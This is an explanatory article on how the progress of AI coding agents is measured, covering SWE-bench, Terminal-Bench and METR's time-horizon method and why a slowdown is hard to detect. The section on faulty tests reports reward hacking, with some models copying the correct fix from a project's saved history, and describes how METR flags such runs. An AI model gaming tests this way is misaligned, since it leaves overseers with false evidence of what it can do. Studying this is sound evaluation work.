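# Measuring how fast AI agents improve at software tasks, and what a slowdown would look like

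## Agents, software tasks and what is meant by pace

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again until it finishes a task. On its own, a language model only produces text, but when connected to a command line and a folder of source code, it can find a bug in a program, change the code and run the program's tests. The tasks that agents can finish have grown from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take a skilled engineer days, and several groups now try to measure how fast they are growing. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do and the risks they pose. These measurements matter because many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to their models' measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete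 Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's founding paper on the subject.

### From language model to agent

A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a program's login code. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* outlines how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. Bolin (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, explains the mechanics in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

Ordinary software surrounding the model first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the programmer's request, standing instructions, a note on the current folder and what the agent may access, and a list of tools. The main tool is a shell, through which a computer accepts typed commands. The model then replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here the reply is a request to print the files that handle logins. The model cannot open files itself, so the surrounding software runs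 the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

Once the code is in its prompt, the model requests a run of the existing tests to see which fail. The error messages also go into the prompt. The model then requests an edit and another test run. In ByteByteGo's example, a linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes, then raises an error, so the model requests another fix and another test run. The loop stops when the model outputs a message instead of a tool request.

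The model itself stays the same throughout; only the prompt grows. An agent corrects its errors because a failed test turns into text that the model reads before its next move, and models differ a good deal in how well they use that text. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 runs, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. (o1 more often gave up early, in 16 runs against 8, though its failures came on harder tasks.)

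Long jobs can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, because an agent may make hundreds of tool requests in a single job. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which can lose details. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists the typical failures: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, drifts from the goal, or reports a half-finished job as done.

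Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold, or a harness. It supplies the tools, the memory and the loop, so any test of an agent tests a model and a scaffold together. How much the scaffold matters is unsettled. Chen and colleagues conclude that it often limits the length of task an agent can complete. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it reran five models on the same tasks under the old system and the new. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five scored significantly better under the old system, but that the effect on METR's overall estimates was fairly small. The two findings may be compatible, since both of METR's systems worked well and a poor scaffold could lower scores far more.

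Agentic software tasks are programming jobs that take many steps, each of which depends on the ones before. One of METR's tasks, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes an expert about nine minutes. Another, writing a script that converts data from one format to another using rules inferred from examples, takes about an hour. Making a trading simulator run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions takes eight hours. A task doesn't count as long just because it contains a lot of work. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split it among them. Debugging a complex system can't be split that way, because each repair exposes the next fault.

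### Why software

Most measurement of agents concerns programming, partly because a computer can check the result by running it. In an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein says that it is very hard to write a program to evaluate whether a story is any good. Running a test suite, by contrast, shows in seconds whether a login function passes the tests, although a function that passes may still have faults.

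Programming tasks are also easy to copy. Each one consists of a folder of files and a set of installed programs, so a tester can start hundreds of identical copies at once and delete them afterwards. METR gives each agent six independent attempts at every task, or around 1,000 runs in all, which would take about a day if nothing broke. In practice, an evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, because things break and people have to review suspicious runs. Human attempts, which provide the comparison, can't be duplicated this way. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work.

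The third reason is that agents that program well may speed up the making of better agents, because AI research consists in large part of writing and running code. Rein says that METR chose its domains partly because the dangers it worries about most depend on ability in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. At least one developer, Anthropic, has written the possibility of AI speeding up AI research into its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause.

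Developers also concentrate on programming, partly because they can use reinforcement learning to train models on work that a program can grade. Rein concedes that a measure built on software will therefore overstate what agents can do elsewhere. He suggests that developers could extend the training methods to other kinds of work fairly easily if those methods are general, but he calls this an open question.

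### Level, rate and change of rate

"AI is progressing fast" can mean at least three things. It may refer to agents' level of ability, which is what they can do today, or to their rate of improvement, which is how much that level rises in a month or a year. It may also mean that the rate itself has gone up, which is acceleration. These don't always go together, since agents can be very capable while hardly improving, or improve quickly from a low base.

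Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best agent can do one-hour tasks today and that the length of task it can do doubles every four months. In a second case, the first year is the same, but doubling then takes eight months.

| Month | Steady doubling (hours) | Doublings so far | Slower after month 12 (hours) | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
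| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 11.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 6 | 22.6 | 4.5 |

On a linear scale, where each centimetre of height stands for the same number of hours, the steady case curves sharply upward even though the doubling time is constant. The agent gains 31 hours in the first 20 months and 32 in the next four. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same height, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 32 to 64, and the steady case becomes a straight line whose slope is the rate.

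The slower case shows why the choice of scale matters for spotting a slowdown. After month 12 the growth rate halves, and on a logarithmic scale the line clearly bends. On a linear scale the bend is easy to miss because the gains soon become larger than they were before the slowdown. The agent gains 4 hours in the four months before the change, then 3.3, 4.7 and 6.6 hours in the next three four-month periods.

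Logarithmic charts can also mislead, because equal vertical distances represent equal multiples of human time, which need not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. In a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are a factor of ten. A model improving at a constant pace would appear to improve quickly up to 30-minute tasks and then slow down.

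The three quantities also differ in how uncertain they are. METR's headline measure is the time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Its level is quite uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that makes all models look twice as good shifts the trend line upward without changing its slope. Such an error also has a limited effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months it would make the forecast date of a given milestone about five months earlier or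 later.

But some errors do not affect all models equally. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, so much of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks.

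A change of rate is the hardest of the three to establish, because it is a difference between two rates that are each uncertain. The most prominent recent claim of such a change is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, which runs from a modest acceleration to a very large one. Outsiders can do little to narrow it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

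### From single functions to human hours

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules used to compare models, have had to change about as fast as the models themselves. In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that each ask for a single function. It scored a model by running its code against tests. Earlier measures compared the text of the code with a reference answer, so they could not distinguish working code from code that only looked right. But writing one function from a clear description is a small part of a programmer's job. By 2023 researchers had turned to SWE-bench, which takes reported problems from real open-source projects, so a model has to find the relevant code among many files before it can fix anything.

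Neither kind of test could show progress over many years. According to Rein, models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best ones score about as high as the errors in the test allow. The benchmark is then saturated and no longer separates good models from better ones. Researchers would move on to a harder benchmark, but a score of 60% on the new one has no fixed relation to 90% on the old one. Kwa and colleagues add that test designers often pick tasks because current models fail them, which distorts any comparison with people.

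In 2025, METR used the time a task takes a person as a common scale for comparing models. Its tasks ranged from a multiple-choice question about file names, which takes three seconds, to a hard engineering problem, which takes eight hours, so GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2025 could go on the same chart. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein on AXRP, raised a good objection: multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same few minutes for people who can do them, yet far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wanted to leave expertise out. Models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions but still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight, and he thinks task length comes closer to capturing what they lacked.

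The new scale had the same problem within a year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she had forecast a best time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set had too few very long tasks for a more precise estimate.

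### Where agents stand in December 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's latest figures come from a new set with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Summarising press coverage of the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have done the tasks.

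A week here means a week of work for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, on a self-contained job with a clear definition of success. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents still do worse on work without a clear definition of success. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Performance on such work is improving, though. Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out borderline above METR's bar, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch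 expects of an employee.

The remaining questions are how fast agents are improving at software tasks and how anyone would know if that improvement slowed. A slowdown is hard to detect because scores level off when a benchmark runs out of hard tasks, whether or not the models are still getting better.

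## Benchmarks that report the share of tasks solved

Most benchmarks for software agents score them by the percentage of tasks they solve. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, which has created a long public record of progress. The scores can show which of two models is better if neither scores near 0% or 100%, but they are a poor guide to how fast models are improving.

### How SWE-bench Verified produces a score

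SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the tasks work. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone had reported that Django's login code queried the database even when no username was given. A programmer fixed this by making the code stop early if the username or password was missing.

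The agent receives the text of the report (the "issue") and a copy of the whole project as it was just before the fix. It edits the code, and its edits form a patch. Grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, so they show whether the problem is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch broke something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. An agent that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%, though a project's maintainers might not accept all 400 patches.

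The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included vague task descriptions and tests that rejected good fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The scaffold can greatly affect a score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds ran it, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Only 8.8 points separate the top thirty entries on the public leaderboard. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet results came from different teams at different dates, so scaffold design may not explain the whole range. But some of the rise in leaderboard scores probably comes from better scaffolds rather than better models.

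### What SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench change

SWE-bench Pro grades patches in the same way. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), its tasks are harder, involve several files and better resist contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. The public part has 731 tasks.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on more than repairing code. Each task gives the agent a command line inside a container, an isolated copy of a small computer system. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests check the container's final state, so the agent can use any method to reach it. The first set, from May 2025, had 80 tasks, including configuring networks, analysing data and fixing security flaws. Claude Opus 4 had the best score at the time, 43.2%. The developers revise the benchmark often, and Snorkel AI lists five versions up to August 2026.

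Scores on both benchmark families have risen quickly. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, an early scaffold, solved about 12.5% of tasks on SWE-bench, and that the best systems of late 2024 solved over 50% on SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 SWE-bench scores below are developers' own figures, collected by R&D World (2026). The latest Terminal-Bench score comes from independent tests published in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

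| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Over 50% (late 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% (2025) | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, then 4.0 | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |

The last row overstates the improvement because the test changed between the two scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed 8 of the 74 tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task. The remaining 66 tasks are worth about 1.5 points each, so Kimi's 2-point lead over the next model is little more than one task.

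In July 2026, the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appeared to show a plateau, mainly because it lacked new entries. When Liu and colleagues retrieved it that month, its two leading entries had each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%. But its entries dated from 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic had already reported 95.5% for Mythos 5.

### Why a percentage flattens

Scores on a fixed set of tasks tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while agents can solve only the easiest tasks, quickly as agents start to solve the bulk of them, and slowly again when few unsolved tasks are left. In an invented example, all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard and agents improve steadily, with their odds of success (successes divided by failures) multiplying by five each year.

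| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | |
| 1 | 0.27 | 21% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 57% | 36 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 87% | 30 |
| 4 | 33 | 97% | 10 |
| 5 | 167 | 99% | 2 |

Over the last three years, the score gains 30 points, then 10, then 2. Progress seems to have almost stopped, even though the odds of solving a task rise by the same factor every year. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which spreads the rise in the score over a longer period, but the score still can't exceed 100%. If a tenth of the tasks reject every correct answer, the score levels off at 90% instead.

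Plotting the odds instead of the percentage helps in theory, but in practice the odds depend on very few tasks when scores are near 100%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the step from 97% to 99% in the example is about 12 tasks, and faulty tests can easily affect more than that.

Real scores show the same effect. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, about one point a month. Over a partly overlapping period of eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points, about seven points a month. Comparing the same two models on an older and a newer benchmark gives cleaner evidence. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Terminal-Bench's developers measured a gap of 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0.

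### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested how common saturation is. They count a benchmark as saturated only when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Similar scores around 30% may therefore indicate a real slowdown, whereas around 95% the benchmark may have too few unsolved tasks left to show further improvement.

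The index divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the error expected from a test of that size. It then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the models are indistinguishable. On 500 tasks, scores of 80% and 77% give 0.94, and scores of 80% and 50% give less than 0.01.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or higher, which the study defines as high or very high saturation. Some of these may be benchmarks where progress has stagnated, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If five models tied at 30% on a benchmark, its index could be close to 1.

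Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two). The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of test items were the two most consistent predictors when the study considered all the factors together. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, which partly follows from how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller expected error.

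Several common safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks generated from templates did not differ significantly from others. Private test sets did not help either, but the sample had only four, so I would not put much weight on that result. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, although differences in age make the comparison uncertain.

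### What pass or fail leaves out

A benchmark may stop distinguishing the best models even though they still differ, because a pass-or-fail score leaves out most of what happened in a run. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by rescoring published runs from eight benchmarks.

One study found that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified were only 3.6 points apart and statistically tied. Neighbouring entries typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two tasks. Errors in the benchmark's tests affect far more tasks than that. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, which would be about 70 patches for an agent scoring near 78%. Correcting for this reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order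 of neighbouring entries is mostly noise.

Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the standard. ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, normally scores models by contest performance, which splits its top ten into three distinguishable groups. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether a model matched the median human, all ten tied. Requiring models to match the contest winner separated the newest ones again, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero, so that standard can't show how much models have improved since.

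Dong and colleagues propose a graded score:

score = log(result ÷ baseline) ÷ log(reference ÷ baseline)

Suppose a database query takes 8 seconds at first and an expert gets it down to 2. An agent that matches the expert scores 1. An agent that gets it down to 4 seconds scores 0.5, and one that gets it down to 1 second scores 1.5, because the scale is logarithmic and each halving of the time counts equally. An invalid answer scores 0, and scores are capped at 3 so that one task can't dominate the average.

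In a small rerun of Terminal-Bench tasks, every attempt by three tied models passed a task about optimising financial portfolios. Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two models, which was about the same as the reference solution. But graded scoring has limited use, because only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity like speedup, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled do. For ordinary bug fixes, the main remedy is still better tests and additional, harder tasks, including project-length ones such as those in SWE-Marathon.

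### Faulty tests, leaked solutions and reward hacking

Tests that are too strict reject correct work, which tends to make progress look slower. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. As models solve the sound tasks, more of their remaining failures come from faulty ones, and the score flattens early. Repairing the faulty tasks then makes the score jump. After Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1% with no change to the model.

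Tests that are too lenient let incorrect patches pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and scores fell by 14.56 points on average. Lenient tests inflate all scores, but they distort the measured rate of improvement only if newer models benefit more or less than older ones. Among the top thirty entries, the stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the patches that had passed the original tests, a range wide enough to distort a comparison between two releases.

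SWE-bench Pro has some tests that accept wrong solutions and others that reject correct ones. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026. By the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had criticised it, finding that lenient tests were the most common problem in 100 audited tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

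Leaked solutions usually make progress look faster than it is. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so their solutions can end up in training data, and later models are more likely to have been trained on them. Given a hint about the Django login task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix from memory. OpenAI found similar recall of some tasks in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it judged contaminated, and the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, which should best show recent progress, all ten fell by more than 20%.

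Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents did better on older issues, as they might if leaks explained the results. This finding is weak evidence against leaks, because the whole benchmark dates from 2023 or earlier and recent models could have seen all of it.

Leaks may also help explain Mythos 5's 95.5%. In its audit, OpenAI judged 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, to be faulty and extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Mythos 5 failed only about 22 tasks in all, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones, either by remembering details of the fixes or by correctly guessing what the tests required.

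Reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, means passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. On SWE-bench Pro, some models copied the correct fix from the project's saved history, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index for that reason. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs its tests in a separate container that the agent can't reach, and its developers try out each new task with an agent told to cheat. More capable agents are probably better at finding loopholes, so open loopholes make progress look faster. When testers close them, scores can fall, which can look like a slowdown.

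## How a time horizon is computed

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time. A percentage score, by contrast, stops rising once agents solve every task in a benchmark, and it means little outside that benchmark. To compute a time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the human times. Each step can introduce errors, and some of these affect newer models more than older ones.

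### The tasks and the people

Kwa and colleagues assembled the first set of 170 tasks (TH1.0) from three collections. METR enlarged it to 228 tasks in January 2026 (TH1.1).

| Collection | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST, varied software tasks | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia (1 minute); make a trading simulator 30 times faster (8 hours) |
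| RE-Bench, machine-learning research engineering | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Study how a model's performance changes with its size |

METR includes the atomic actions to measure models from before 2023. GPT-2, for instance, has a horizon of two seconds. HCAST covers nearly everything from a minute upwards. Kwa and colleagues describe ten-minute tasks as about the easiest meaningful steps in a real software project, such as configuring a common package. One-hour tasks are the shortest that could be worth paying for on their own.

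To get human times, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. They generally received the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. They succeeded in 236 of 249 timed attempts at atomic actions, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow attempt has less influence on the geometric mean than on the ordinary average. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks in the first set, so researchers estimated them. RE-Bench tasks are instead all rated at eight hours, and an agent passes by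 matching the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, though the 2025 paper used about eight runs. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model may process. METR counts every run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it sets the pass mark to represent human performance, so an agent that far exceeds the mark gets no extra credit.

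METR also checks the runs for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR separately checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that runs out could fail a task it is able to do.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, according to this formula:

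log-odds(p) = b × (log2 h − log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and success is as likely as failure, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds are then 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of success. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, which gives log-odds of −1.2 and a 23% chance. An 80% chance requires odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

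The fitting software finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It fits each agent separately and doesn't use release dates, so the rising trend on METR's chart isn't built into the formula.

Some tasks are near-copies of each other, and an agent that is good at one is likely to be good at the rest. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families. TH1.1 has about 80 families, with up to 20 tasks in each. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

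A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by resampling the data. The software draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to each of many such samples, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. In METR's TH1.1 figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. On the older task set, the upper end was 1,268 minutes. The interval narrowed mainly because METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

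These errors are highly correlated across models because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the sample contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model that can attempt them looks better. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, not that it has an even chance at each one, which is among the common misreadings METR addresses on its time horizons page. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again on the same task would therefore often give the same result.

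Nearly all the tasks used to measure time horizons concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do all intellectual work that takes two hours. Most jobs also involve other people, prior knowledge and goals that no program can score, so even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that agents could automate every job with an eight-hour day.

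People who want to delegate work might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. The formula and example above would give a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Does failure strike at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, suggesting that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon in minutes, so it halves with every additional h minutes. The model has no separate slope, so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 39 minutes.

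| Human time | METR's curve, b = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 8% | under 0.01% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts about three times. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the model implies. The failure rate could still be constant within each task if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If some eight-hour tasks are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible, the easy ones keep the average success rate up at lengths where success on the hard ones has dropped to zero, which makes the combined curve flatter.

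Alexander Barry compared several curves in an analysis for METR (2026). One was a Weibull survival curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall over time. Ord's model is the special case in which that risk stays constant. Barry fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out, then used it to predict the results on that family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The data therefore fit a gradual decline better than a strictly constant failure rate, but they aren't enough to show which gradual curve is right.

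The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models. Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing the failures lowered the 50% horizon. Across recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

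Until March 2026, METR's software also contained a mistake that made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had made progress look slightly faster than it was.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. In his view, they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and the harder tasks at each length lower the true figure more than the easier ones raise it. An error that large is hard to reconcile with a later reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and Fithian. Their statistical model includes the variation in difficulty, and for the strongest AI systems its success curves are nearly the same as those of a plain logistic fit. Moss expects his correction to move forecast dates by at most about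 a year, because it shifts the level of the trend.

### Too few long tasks

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks. Barry suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench, and that a few such tasks can change a horizon substantially.

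shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had already made a similar point about the previous year's models. The best of them had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. Because the topics of the tasks are public, a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend. It does less for the newest points on the chart, and those are the points that would have to reveal a slowdown.

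METR warns that any TH1.1 measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks in November 2026 that raise that limit, but these rely mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

### Does difficulty rise evenly with human time?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. This is roughly right across the whole set of tasks. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success across tasks. Even with a good overall fit, the assumption can fail for some range of task lengths.

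Nguyen and Fithian looked for such a stretch in October 2026. They still assumed that each system has a single level of ability, but replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a curve whose slope could vary. Their fuller model also gave each task its own difficulty, estimated from which systems passed it, as in item-response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

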